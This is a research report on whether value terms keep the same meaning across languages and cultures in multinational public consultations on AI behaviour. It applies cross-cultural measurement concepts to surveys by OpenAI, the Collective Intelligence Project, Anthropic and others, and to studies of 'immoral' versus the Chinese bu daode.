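# Do value terms mean the same thing across languages and cultures in multinational AI consultations?

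## What has to be the same before answers from different countries can be compared?

AI companies and civic groups have begun to ask people in many countries how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with its own written rules for its models. The *Global Dialogues*, run by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), gather such views at regular intervals. This report uses "consultation" for any organised attempt to collect the public's views on AI behaviour, by survey, interview or deliberation. The answers consist largely of value terms, which are words for a desired or undesired quality of behaviour, such as "respectful", "harmful" or "fair". People who use the same term may not mean the same concept by it. Researchers in cross-cultural psychology, the field that compares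 people from different societies, worked out most of the vocabulary for this problem long before anyone consulted the public about AI.

In an invented example used throughout, a developer runs a consultation in English, Japanese and Spanish. One statement reads "The assistant should be respectful"; the Japanese version uses *keii no aru* and the Spanish version *respetuoso*. About 85 percent of participants agree in each language. The developer concludes that people in all three groups want a respectful assistant. To score a model on that quality, the engineers run a simple check on thousands of replies for whether each one insults the user.

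The three majorities count as having endorsed the same thing only if the three words name one concept, or at least concepts that overlap in the part that matters. Participants must also mean roughly the same thing by "agree", and the people who answered must be comparable samples of their societies. Before the developer can claim that the model has the quality people asked for, the absence of insults must also be a sign of respect in all three groups.

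### From a concept to a score

Respect is what psychologists call a construct: a concept that a researcher wants a question or rating to measure and that nobody can observe directly. The statement about the assistant is an item, meaning one question, statement or text that participants answer or rate. The check for insults is a behavioural indicator, an observable feature of an AI system's output that someone scores as a sign of a value. Between the construct and the indicator lie several steps, and different people take them:

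1. **Concept.** Each participant has some idea of what treating a person with respect involves.
2. **Word.** The organisers and their translators choose a word in each language to stand for that idea.
3. **Answer.** The participant reads the item, connects the word to an idea, and picks "agree" or "disagree".
4. **Summary.** The organisers count the answers and write one sentence about them, in one language.
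5. **Indicator.** The developer picks a feature of the model's output and scores it.

The answer at step 3 records that a person approves of whatever the word brought to mind, but not what that was. At step 5 the word has a definite meaning again, but the developer has supplied it.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a framework borrowed from political science to divide the developer's end of this chain into steps. They start from the "background concept", the loose collection of meanings that people attach to a term. Someone has to narrow this to a "systematized concept", an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. The measurement instruments (annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules) come next, followed by the measurements. Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups, such as women, people over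 40 and people with disabilities, and picks a definition. Next the evaluator searches the research literature for linguistic patterns that demean people, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The score is the sum of the counts for each pattern. The evaluator settles all of this before anyone decides who will annotate the text or how.

The reason for keeping the stages apart is partly political. Wallach and colleagues argue that people who are not engineers can contest a written definition but will struggle to contest one that exists only inside a classifier. The developer in the invented case went straight from the word to the check, so a Japanese participant had no definition to object to. That shortcut seems to be common in AI research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of papers that try to align models with human values, found that 79 percent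 of them neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", while 90 percent treated values as measurable.

Researchers speak of conceptual equivalence, or construct equivalence, when a term or scale refers to the same construct in every group. The questionnaires can differ, but the concepts must match, and there is some reason to doubt that they do for words close in meaning to "respectful". In *Cross-cultural Analysis of the Concept of Politeness*, ten American and ten Japanese adults in Arizona ranked seven adjectives by their closeness to "polite" or to its usual Japanese counterpart, *teineina*. Eight of the Americans put "considerate" in one of the top two places, compared with four of the Japanese. Four Americans ranked "friendly" second or third, and no Japanese participant did. Yet when the same people explained how they would teach a child to be polite, both groups talked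 first about phrases such as "please" and then about other people's feelings. Consideration was therefore part of the Japanese participants' idea of politeness when they talked about teaching a child, but further from it when they ranked adjectives. A study of twenty people, nearly all graduate students, cannot establish what Japanese speakers mean by a word. But the results make it plausible that a word and its dictionary translation cover different ranges of meaning, and that the difference researchers find depends on how they ask the question.

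The Spanish word may have yet another emphasis. A Spanish-speaking mother in the United States, quoted in *Latine mothers' conceptions of bien educado in U.S. Latine adolescents*, linked being *respetuoso* to greeting people on arrival and being a little more personable. *The neuroscience of respect* notes that cultures around the world value respect but have different norms for showing it, such as honorific titles and polite speech towards parents in Asian cultures. If the Japanese participants in the invented case meant this kind of politeness, a reply in blunt, familiar Japanese would not be respectful in their sense, but it would pass the developer's check because it contains no insult.

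### Construct bias, method bias and item bias

*Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) is the standard account of these problems. It defines bias as a mismatch between differences in scores and differences in what the scores are supposed to measure. Its first example is a test question about the capital of Poland. The question is a fair way to compare how many pupils in each country know that Warsaw is the capital, but as a measure of general geographical knowledge it favours pupils in central Europe over pupils in Australia. The same question can therefore be fair or biased, depending on what researchers conclude from the answers.

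Whether a questionnaire is biased depends on which groups are being compared. One that distorts a comparison of Germans with Japanese may work well for Germans and Danes. A developer therefore cannot assume that a "validated" respect scale will work for every comparison.

**Construct bias** lies in the concept itself: the groups do not share the construct, or share only part of it. The usual example is filial piety, the conduct of a good son or daughter. According to van de Vijver (1998), in *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence*, the core of the Western concept is love and respect, while the Chinese concept also takes in active care for parents who can no longer support themselves. A questionnaire built on the Western idea misses a large part of the Chinese one. A questionnaire built on the Chinese idea asks Western respondents about duties that they only loosely connect with the subject.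 (The line does not run neatly along national borders, either. Van de Vijver and Tanzer mention Turkish research in which help with household chores mattered less to parents with more education.)

A term can mean different things even in countries that share a language, and "hate speech" is a likely example. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cites a study in which annotators from five English-speaking countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and South Africa) disagreed significantly about what constitutes hate speech. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether they held different concepts or applied the same concept differently to particular texts. But if a consultation asked them all whether an assistant should avoid "hate speech", a large majority in each country would probably say yes.

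**Method bias** comes from the way of asking or sampling, and it has three forms.

*Sample bias* arises when the groups differ in something other than the construct. He and van de Vijver (2012), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, give the example of treating college students from different countries as matched samples. Enrolment rates and the quality of college education differ so much between richer and poorer countries that students may be a far more select group in some countries than in others. The same problem could affect Global Dialogues, which recruit through the online panel Prolific, because panel members may resemble their compatriots much more closely in one country than in another.

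*Instrument bias* comes from the form of the questions or the answer scale. In a study by Hui and Triandis that van de Vijver and Tanzer describe, Hispanic respondents chose the ends of a five-point scale more often than white Americans did, but the difference disappeared on a ten-point scale. *Culture is Everywhere* describes the opposite habit, a preference for the midpoint. People who endorse individualism choose the midpoint less often, even when the question has nothing to do with culture. On the rating scales that AI researchers constantly use, a "3 out of 5" for the respectfulness of a reply may therefore mean that the rater found it only moderately respectful, or that the rater tends to avoid strong ratings.

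*Administration bias* comes from the interaction in which answers are collected. He and van de Vijver cite a survey of political knowledge in which African American respondents answered fewer questions correctly when the interviewer was European American. Most AI consultations have no interviewer, which may reduce this bias, since there is some evidence that people do less to manage the impression they make when they answer online. Deliberation still involves other people, though. Participants in Global Dialogues spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for collective discussion and consensus-building, and how willing people are to disagree with a group of strangers could well vary between cultures.

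**Item bias** is a problem with a single item. English anxiety questionnaires often ask about "butterflies in the stomach". Dutch has the same expression, but van de Vijver and Tanzer note that Dutch speakers often use it for falling in love, so a Dutch respondent who ticks that item may not be anxious. Every translated statement in a consultation carries this risk. Prolific says the questions for Global Dialogues are put into seven languages through automated translation and human cultural adaptation. Researchers can also look for biased items statistically, by comparing how people from different groups answer an item when they have the same level of the construct being measured.

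A real case can fall under more than one heading. *CuBEs* (2026), a project that asks annotators whether an AI reply shows a given behaviour, includes an item about *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation of illness. The reply rejects the explanation but agrees to record the visit blamed for the illness alongside the symptoms, and the answer options differ over whether this still lends the belief legitimacy. If Filipino and German annotators split only on this text, the item is probably at fault, because only the Filipino group already knows about *usog*. If they split in the same way on every text about false beliefs, they may disagree about what it means to indulge a false belief.

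Van de Vijver treats construct bias as the hardest kind to recover from, because without a common construct there is nothing to compare. Method and item bias can distort the scores even when the construct is intact, so a claim such as "Spanish speakers care more about respect than Japanese speakers" can fail even if both groups meant the same thing by "respect". The developer in the invented case wants to say that everyone endorsed the same thing, not that one group cares more than another. Construct bias is therefore the main danger, though method bias can also inflate the majorities.

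### Why the percentages settle so little

Equal levels of agreement in two countries are weak evidence that people there understand a term the same way. Van de Vijver and Tanzer quote Szalay's 1981 comparison of the English word "corruption" with its dictionary equivalent in Korean, *pup'ae*. Both groups condemned corruption, but the Americans saw it as morally wrong and a crime, while the Koreans saw it as bad because it interferes with government and has bad social consequences, not as a moral wrong. The comparison is old and generalizes about whole nations, so it should not be taken as a description of Koreans today, but it still illustrates the problem. Nearly everyone in both countries would agree with a survey item saying that corruption is bad. The difference would show only if the survey asked about a case where the two meanings lead to different judgments, perhaps a bribe that disrupts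 nothing.

Identical answers can also have different causes. A personality questionnaire for young people asked whether they drop litter indoors if they cannot see a bin. The question was part of a scale for detecting respondents who try to make themselves look good. Singaporean adolescents scored extremely high on that scale compared with British ones. Singapore fines people heavily for littering, and van de Vijver and Tanzer conclude that a "no" there reflects how people actually behave. A British adolescent who gives the same answer may be trying to look good.

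Another weakness of the statement in the invented case is that almost nobody would reject it. Some people tend to agree with statements whatever their content. He and van de Vijver report that this habit, known as acquiescence, is more common among people of low socioeconomic status in collectivist cultures. It could account for part of an 85 percent majority, and much of the rest could come from people agreeing because the statement uses a word that sounds good in any language.

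Unequal percentages can also mislead, by suggesting a difference in values where there may be none. Researchers gave the same reasoning test to first-year students in Austria and Chile without enforcing the manual's 25-minute limit. Average scores did not differ significantly, but over 90 percent of the Austrians finished within 25 minutes, compared with only 55 percent of the Chileans. Had the researchers enforced the limit, they might have mistaken a difference in pace for a difference in reasoning ability. Van de Vijver and Tanzer suggest a similar problem with measuring attitudes. If interviewers asked young people in France and the Netherlands about soft drugs face to face, stricter French law might make the French more guarded, and an anonymous questionnaire might show a different pattern. Likewise, if only 60 percent of the Japanese participants had agreed that the assistant should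 be respectful, the developer would not know why. The participants might want less respect from a machine, but they might also have avoided the strong end of the scale, or taken *keii no aru* to mean a degree of deference that seems odd in software.

### One questionnaire for everyone, or one for each culture

Researchers who want to avoid these errors have to decide whose concepts the questions will use. Those who take an etic approach look for what holds across cultures and typically use the same instrument, often a Western one, in each place. Those who take an emic approach build their concepts from within each culture. According to Lancaster University, the linguist Kenneth Pike took the two words from "phonetic" and "phonemic". Phonetics describes speech sounds in terms that fit any language, while phonemics identifies the differences in sound that matter to speakers of a particular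 language.

He and van de Vijver distinguish three options, from least to most change: adoption (closely translating an existing instrument), adaptation (translating some items and changing others) and assembly (composing a new instrument). Adoption is cheap and keeps scores comparable, provided the original concept fits everywhere. Assembly fits the local culture best but rules out numerical comparison of scores. He and van de Vijver say that local validity and comparability can be incompatible goals.

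Personality studies that rely on one culture's questionnaire can miss traits that another culture's would measure. Psychologists in China developed their own questionnaire because they thought an adapted Western one would miss dimensions such as "face" and "harmony". Later researchers gave Chinese and American participants both the Chinese questionnaire and a widely used Western one. The Western questionnaire did not cover the Chinese factor of interpersonal relatedness, and the Chinese questionnaire did not cover openness. The researchers would not have found either gap if everyone had answered only one questionnaire, however good the translation. This procedure, in which each culture builds its own questionnaire and all groups then answer all of them, is called the convergence approach. It is laborious because participants have to complete every questionnaire.

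In decentring, the more economical alternative, teams from several cultures write the instrument together and keep only the items that suit all of them. Removing what is particular to one culture improves comparability. Berry argues in *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics* that researchers can use the two traditions in sequence. They start with a concept from their own culture (the imposed etic), study how people in the other culture think about the matter (the emic), and then compare only what the two cultures have in common (the derived etic).

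The developer could begin a modest version of this before anyone writes the statement about respect. In an example from Van de Vijver and Tanzer, researchers studying loneliness in Austria and China would ask adults in each country to list the traits and behaviours that go with it, and would write a common questionnaire only if the lists were essentially the same. They also warn about studies that depend on a single key word, as one on everyday "injustice" did, and recommend checking the word's connotations separately, for instance through free word associations. The consultation could likewise ask people in each language what a respectful assistant does and what a disrespectful one does. Perhaps all three lists would include not insulting the user, while the Japanese list added the right level of formality and the Spanish list a proper greeting. He and van de Vijver's advice on filial piety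 would then apply, which is to compare the groups on the part they all recognise and state openly that this part does not cover the whole concept in every group. The developer could keep the check for insults as a measure of the common part, but could no longer call its result a score for respectfulness in Japanese.

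## How have multinational AI consultations dealt with language so far?

Organisers of the main AI consultations have rarely begun by asking speakers of each language what a value term covers. Some avoided translation by admitting only people who read English. Others let people use their own languages and relied on software to translate the answers or sort them into English categories.

OpenAI conducted its August 2025 study in English. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used several languages for Global Dialogues. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) describes a pilot, and its *Democracy and AI* (2025) covers six further rounds. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), the company's model Claude interviewed Claude users. Two research teams used translated questionnaires. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues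 (2026) surveyed people in 13 countries for Google. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had people in four countries choose between imaginary AI systems.

| Project | Participants | Languages | What people responded to | How the answers were combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | English texts; reasons in any language | Four AI replies to each prompt | Comparison with a model's ranking; proposals by researchers and models |
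| Global Dialogues pilot | 1,200 people in 68 countries | 8 | Forty questions on scenarios, values, outcomes and cultural preferences | Percentages by country and region |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries | 7 | Set questions and other participants' statements | Votes, with software ranking statements by consensus |
| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | 70 | Open interview questions | Claude classifiers using one set of categories |
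| Van Liemt and colleagues | 5,629 people in 13 countries | 10 | Open and standard questions | Percentages, plus themes from translated answers |
| Carroll and colleagues | 829 people in 4 countries | 3 | Pairs of AI systems with different ethical features | A statistical model of choices |

None of these publications reports a test of whether the key terms or categories meant the same thing in every language.

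### One language for everyone

About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. The researchers showed each person 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, rather than asking whether a model should be "fair" or "respectful". Each prompt came with four possible replies. The researchers had generated three of them to represent different realistic opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from the model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the replies, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote their own.

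Ranking concrete replies avoids part of the problem with value terms. If a Kenyan and a Chilean both put the same reply last, they have at least rejected the same text, even if they would describe its fault differently. Value terms were involved again when OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants did not review that document. A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, used it to rank the same four replies. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on the sections about fairness, objectivity and honesty, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

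The fairness result depends on model judgments at two stages. GPT-5 Thinking first graded how relevant each conversation was to a section of the Spec, and OpenAI counted only conversations with the top grade. The ranker then determined what the section implied for the four replies. High agreement on fairness therefore means that people's rankings matched a model's interpretation of OpenAI's fairness rules, in conversations that a model had classified as being about fairness. It does not show that participants would have described the issue as fairness. OpenAI acknowledges that a different ranker might interpret the Spec differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this one. Such training might also help the ranker predict people's preferences without much help from the Spec. Running the ranker again without the Spec would show how much of the 80 percent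 is due to the Spec.

An average can also hide a small group that disagrees. If the 80 percent figure measures agreement on pairs of replies, random rankings would match the ranker's half the time. A country supplying 5 percent of the participants could agree with the ranker no more often than chance, and the overall figure would still be 80 percent if everyone else averaged just under 82.

Requiring English rules out mistranslation as the reason two countries ranked the replies differently, but it does not ensure that participants share the same concepts. A Japanese participant can read the English word "respectful" and think of *keii*, and the annotators from five English-speaking countries disagreed about hate speech without any translation. Some questions also cannot be tested in English. Japanese verb endings can make a reply too familiar, and English verbs have no such endings, so rankings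 of English replies cannot show whether the model would choose the right level of politeness in Japanese.

The rule excludes hardly anyone in Britain but a great many people in countries such as Japan, Mexico and Chile. The participants who remain in those countries are probably more educated and more used to foreign media than their neighbours. They may also resemble the British participants more than their neighbours do, which would make countries seem to agree more than they do. This is sample bias, as described in the previous section, and OpenAI lists it among the study's limitations. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, were harsher about their own English-only pilot in six countries, which they called "exclusionary by design". They had screened for fluent English, but some people still answered in other languages.

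OpenAI's participants could write their reasons in their native language. In one of its procedures, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes to the Spec, and a reasoning model then judged whether each participant's reasons supported each change, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The model may have been comparing a reason in Spanish with a proposal in English, so differences in meaning could have affected its judgements. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants and says that its interpretation may not match what they intended. It has released the data, so bilingual readers could check a sample of the model's judgements.

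### Agreeing with a translation

Global Dialogues admit people who do not read English, but they do not cover everyone's first language. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a case study for the recruitment company Prolific, describes rounds of 1,000 people from more than 70 countries. (CIP reports 10,000 participants across six rounds in 2025, so either some rounds were larger or the two organisations count differently.) With only seven languages for more than 70 countries, some participants presumably answer in a second language. Prolific sets regional quotas in proportion to population, so if 8.5 percent of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5 percent of the sample should too. Where participants are hard to find, people from any country in the region can join on a first-come, first-served basis, so the region's figures may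 depend heavily on whichever country filled the places.

The dialogues take place on Remesh, where participants write answers in their own words and vote on each other's. The software translates each answer for participants who use other languages, and an algorithm ranks the statements by consensus. Suppose a participant in Bogotá writes that an assistant should be *respetuoso*. A participant in Osaka sees a Japanese translation, perhaps *teineina*, and votes in favour. The tally shows two people agreeing on one statement, although they have endorsed different sentences. Neither is likely to notice a poor translation, because each sees the statement only in their own language.

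Translation may have left small traces in the published results. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, lists open answers about AI with the number of participants who agreed with each. Thirty-four people agreed with "She understood exactly what I meant", and 39 with an answer that begins "When he says he understands". The writers may think of their chatbots as women or men, or they may have written in a language that leaves the pronoun out, as Spanish usually does, and the translation software supplied one. This matters because Agnew discusses these answers in connection with whether people attribute consciousness to AI.

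The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also uses what it calls bridging-based aggregation. Bridging methods generally favour statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree, which helps find common ground but could also reward vagueness. "AI should be fair" can win votes everywhere because each group can supply its own idea of fairness, while a statement about who should get a loan would split them. CIP reports consistent patterns across cultures in 2025, including widespread concern about fairness and strong preferences for transparency. Those patterns may be real, but such broad words would produce similar patterns even if people meant different things by them.

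Its more concrete questions are easier to interpret. For instance, 28 percent of participants thought that an AI system should overrule existing rules or authorities when it calculates that doing so would produce a better result. "Better" is still open to interpretation, but the question describes something a system might do. The Collective Intelligence Project had already concluded from the pilot that scenarios were particularly good at helping people think through trade-offs.

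CIP feeds the survey answers into Weval, its platform for evaluating AI models. Experts, academics and civic groups use Weval to turn public priorities into prompts and scoring criteria, which AI companies and governments can use to test a model. In one exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to define political bias. It produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with more than 70 percent consensus across the political groups. All the participants lived in one country, so the organisers did not have to decide whether "bias" meant the same thing in other languages.

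Some of CIP's other evaluations start from local languages. For Samiksha, a project in India, CIP worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, which pays workers across the country to do data tasks. The project has collected more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual evaluations. This approach is close to what the previous section called assembly, where researchers build an instrument within a culture instead of importing one. It suits the setting, but a score for "usefulness" from Samiksha may not be comparable with one from Brazil. By contrast, a worldwide priority taken from Global Dialogues, such as "transparency", needs criteria that apply to everybody, and CIP describes no step at which each language group confirms that the criteria match what it meant.

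### Seventy languages, one set of categories

Anthropic asked people about their hopes and concerns for AI without giving them value terms to respond to. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, which followed a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Claude asked people what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision or to what they valued. Classifiers built on Claude then assigned each person one main hope and any number of concerns.

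Open questions let people choose their own words, so the problem of equivalence moves to the categories used to sort their answers. One category of hopes, "financial independence", was more common in East Asia (15 percent) than in any other region. Anthropic's researchers read these East Asian answers and found that many connected money with family obligations and filial piety. One Korean user wanted to pay for their parents' retirement. An entrepreneur in Honduras, quoted for the same category, imagined relaxing while the AI built the wealth. The label fits both, since both want money from AI, but someone who saw only the percentages would take "independence" to mean much the same in both places and miss that the Korean user wanted the money to meet an obligation.

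A gap between regions is just as hard to interpret. The classifiers found concern about surveillance and privacy in 17 percent of interviews from Western Europe and 7 percent from East Asia. With roughly 15,000 and 10,000 people in the two regions, chance is not a plausible explanation. Western Europeans may simply worry more about being watched. Several features of the study could also have produced part of the gap:

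- *The order of the questions.* People described their hopes first and then said what would go against them. East Asia had the highest share of people hoping for personal transformation (19 percent). A person who has just talked about self-improvement may think of mental laziness before thinking of surveillance.
- *Who answered.* All the participants were Claude users, and those in Seoul may differ from their compatriots in other ways than those in Paris do.
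- *What people will say.* The category includes authoritarian control, which some people may prefer not to discuss with an American company's software.
- *Where the categories divide.* Hacking and fraud belong under "malicious use". If people in one region talk about privacy mainly as a matter of leaks and scams, their worries may end up there.
- *The classifiers.* They may recognise a worry about surveillance more reliably in French than in Japanese.

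The classifiers may have missed more mentions of surveillance in the East Asian interviews, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If people in both regions had raised the subject equally often, the classifiers would have had to catch East Asian mentions at only about two-fifths the rate of Western European ones to produce the published figures (7 percent against 17). They can hardly have been that poor at East Asian interviews in general, since they found more concern there than worldwide about cognitive atrophy (18 percent against 16) and loss of meaning (13 against 12). If they had caught East Asian mentions at 80 percent of the Western European rate, the corrected East Asian figure would still be just under 9 percent, leaving most of the gap. So people in the East Asian interviews probably did mention surveillance less often, though the classifiers' accuracy cannot settle whether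 they care less about it.

Anthropic summarizes the regional pattern as the West worrying about who owns and controls AI, while East Asia worries more about what using it does to people. Bilingual coders could check that reading by labeling a few hundred interviews from each region without seeing Claude's labels, then comparing the two sets. Anthropic's article mentions no such comparison and leaves the details of its methods to an appendix. Anthropic took the same approach in a later analysis of work and the economy, using classifiers to infer people's occupations and feelings from passing remarks.

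### What people took the question to mean

Van Liemt and colleagues came closest to checking how people understood a concept before measuring it. Near the start of their survey, before showing respondents any list of options, they asked, "What is your understanding of the word culture?" Europeans tended to mention music, literature and history. Respondents in Asia more often mentioned ancestors and the nation, and those in sub-Saharan Africa described a total way of life. The researchers used automatic translation for the answers, and team members reviewed the results.

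These answers help interpret responses to the standard questions that followed. Respondents chose, from a list of 19, the three social identities that mattered most when they thought about culture. Sixty percent of Italians chose education, compared with 15 percent of Americans and 12 percent of Germans. Italians may well value education more, but the Italian word *cultura* can also mean the learning of a well-read person, and anyone who read it that way would naturally choose education. The word cannot fully explain the difference, because Portuguese also uses *cultura* and only 21 percent of Brazilians chose education. Van Liemt and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but they warn that different interpretations of terms could affect how comparable the results are.

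Another pair of questions shows how a follow-up can reveal different meanings behind the same answer. The researchers asked whether any aspects of a respondent's culture should "NEVER" appear in generative AI tools. The share who said yes ranged from 23 percent in Mexico to 43 percent in Cameroon. The researchers then asked which aspects. A Nigerian respondent wrote "prayers", a subject for the tools to avoid. An Indian respondent wrote "stereotypical representations of my country", and a Brazilian objected to commercial depictions of samba and Carnival that ignore their context. The last two seem to be objecting to bad depictions and might have accepted good ones. A developer who read only the percentages might block all three subjects.

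The choice of languages still limits the comparison. The team translated the survey for nine countries but used English in India and Nigeria to reduce technical barriers in these multilingual countries. It also weighted the combined sample by population, so India's English-language responses influence the combined figures more than any other country's responses.

In a study by Carroll and colleagues, the meaning of one principle's label changed in translation. The study covered 11 principles that recur in AI ethics guidelines, such as privacy and transparency. Each participant imagined a medical, financial or educational setting and chose 11 times between two AI systems, each with four of the principles. A short list under each principle explained it in practical terms. One principle was "non-maleficence", the duty not to cause harm. The German label was *Kein Schaden*, "no harm", but the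 Chinese label was *wu eyi*, which means having no ill intent. In all three languages, the list under the label included avoiding even unintentional harm.

Non-maleficence counted for much less in the choices of Chinese participants than in the sample as a whole. Its Chinese label may not explain the gap, because privacy, whose Chinese label is the ordinary word, fell by almost the same amount. An odd label also doesn't always come with an unusual result. German participants saw *Gemeinwohl*, "the common good", where English speakers saw "beneficence", but the weight they gave it did not differ significantly from the average.

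There is a further complication, which comes from how researchers estimate preferences from choices. In a model of this kind, the probability that someone picks system A over system B is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(V_A-V_B)}}$$

Here $V$ is the sum of the weights a person gives to a system's features, and $s$ is the scale, or how consistently the person's choices follow those weights. Researchers can estimate only the product of the two from the data, so people who care a great deal but choose erratically look the same as people who care little but choose carefully. Carroll and colleagues found that one set of weights could not describe all four countries. The countries therefore differ in preferences, in scale or in both, but the test does not show which.

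Chinese participants put fairness and transparency ahead of privacy, which came first in the sample as a whole. Scale alone cannot explain this difference, because it would shrink every weight in the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. Still, some of the general weakness of the Chinese preferences could come from less consistent choices, perhaps because the Chinese participants came from a different online panel or found the labels less clear. The same doubt applies to the largest group in the study, the 47 percent whom Carroll and colleagues call "ethically disengaged" and who were more likely to be Chinese. They showed almost no preference among the principles apart from a slight one for responsibility, and people who clicked nearly at random would produce much the same result.

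### How often researchers try out their questions

Talking through the questions with a few people in each country before the survey began could reveal many of these difficulties. This seems to be unusual in AI research. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that reported surveys of the public about AI, most of them published between 2022 and January 2024. In 38 of them, the researchers did not report testing their materials before collecting data. Eleven papers had no author from the countries under study, and only six had an author from the Global South. Some teams may have tested their questions without saying so, and practice may have improved since. Van Liemt and colleagues, for example, tested their survey on 287 people to see whether those people understood it and considered it culturally appropriate.

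Tahaei and colleagues learned the value of such testing from their own pilot, in which they asked people to write down a story they had heard about the benefits or risks of AI. Before launching it, they went through the questions with people who had spent most of their lives in countries the team did not know well, and learned that a "story" in Japanese could be a factual event or a piece of gossip. An answer might therefore describe something that happened or repeat a rumour the person did not believe. The researchers say they would not have noticed this by themselves.

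Long discussions give participants more room to explain what they mean. In *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) describe sessions of three and a half or six hours that they held with members of the public of varied age, gender and AI knowledge in Nigeria, Japan and Germany. Participants discussed what a desirable future with generative AI would look like in education, public services or the arts, worked out who would be affected, and proposed measures to reach it. Someone who calls a use of AI "harmful" in such a session can say whom it harms and what should be done about it, and the others can object. The researchers still have to compare the three countries' conclusions afterwards, and far fewer people can take part than in an online survey.

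## Do words such as "harmful", "immoral" and "respectful" have counterparts in other languages?

Consultation organisers have seldom asked people what a value term covers, but psychologists have done so for a few moral words. Some of the clearest evidence concerns "immoral" and *bu daode*, its dictionary translation in Chinese. When researchers ask for examples, English speakers and mainland Chinese speakers name largely different behaviours, even though bilingual speakers accept the translation.

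### What people call immoral

In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) asked whether people use "immoral" for especially harmful behaviour or for especially uncivilised behaviour. They first had about 600 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" in English or Chinese, then sorted the 1,259 usable examples into 46 categories. Stealing was the most common example in Vancouver and Melbourne, and killing was in the top ten in both. In Shanghai, littering and spitting on the street came first, and almost no Chinese participants mentioned killing. How often each category came up was strongly correlated between Vancouver and Melbourne (r = .89, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none) but almost uncorrelated between Vancouver and Shanghai (r = .07).

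Students asked for an example of immoral behaviour may not think of killing but may still consider it immoral. Buchtel and colleagues therefore asked another 480 students to label each of 26 behaviours "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". The table shows the percentage who chose "immoral" for eight of the behaviours. The Western group combines Canadians and Australians.

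| Behaviour | Western | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |
| Stealing someone's belongings | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Cheating on your spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Ethnic prejudice against someone | 65 | 54 | 55 |
| Being disrespectful to your parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Casual sex with many people | 17 | 76 | 64 |
| Littering | 20 | 35 | 67 |
| Spitting on the public street | 11 | 42 | 70 |

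The other 58 percent of the Beijing students all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" for murder, and Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students see killing as a matter for the law. The answer options may have widened the gap. Murder is inconsiderate, but an English speaker might refuse to call it that because the word is much too weak. Some Beijing students may have rejected *bu daode* for the same reason, and might have said yes if the researchers had simply asked whether killing is *bu daode*.

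In the last of the three studies, 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese sorted the same behaviours and also rated each for harmfulness and incivility on six-point scales. Americans rated the behaviours they called immoral 1.65 points more harmful than those they called merely wrong, but only 0.69 points more uncivilised. Chinese participants showed a larger difference in incivility (0.84 points) than in harm (0.36 points). Across the 26 behaviours, the percentage of Americans choosing "immoral" correlated very strongly with the American harm ratings (r = .92). The Chinese percentage correlated strongly with the Chinese incivility ratings (r = .83) and at most weakly with the harm ratings (r = .27).

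The study closely ties *bu daode* to the Chinese word for "uncivilised", but it does not show that either word matches an English one. "Uncivilised" is also a value term, and it seems to translate no better than "immoral". American and Chinese ratings of the 26 behaviours as uncivilised were almost uncorrelated (r = .14).

In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) studied both pairs of words. They asked some participants to list at least five immoral behaviours and others to list at least five uncultured ones. The Chinese version used *bu daode* for "immoral" and *bu wenming* for "uncultured", and a Lithuanian group answered in Lithuanian. Between 49 and 65 people contributed to each of the six lists.

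Of the Americans asked about immoral behaviour, 82 percent mentioned killing and 78 percent stealing. Those asked about uncultured behaviour mentioned swearing, farting and picking one's nose. Stealing was the only behaviour in both American top tens. In Chinese, being loud, littering and spitting were the three most common answers for both words, and the top tens shared seven behaviours. Only one Chinese participant gave killing as an example of *bu daode*. The Lithuanian top tens shared three behaviours, so the Lithuanians distinguished the two words nearly as sharply as the Americans did.

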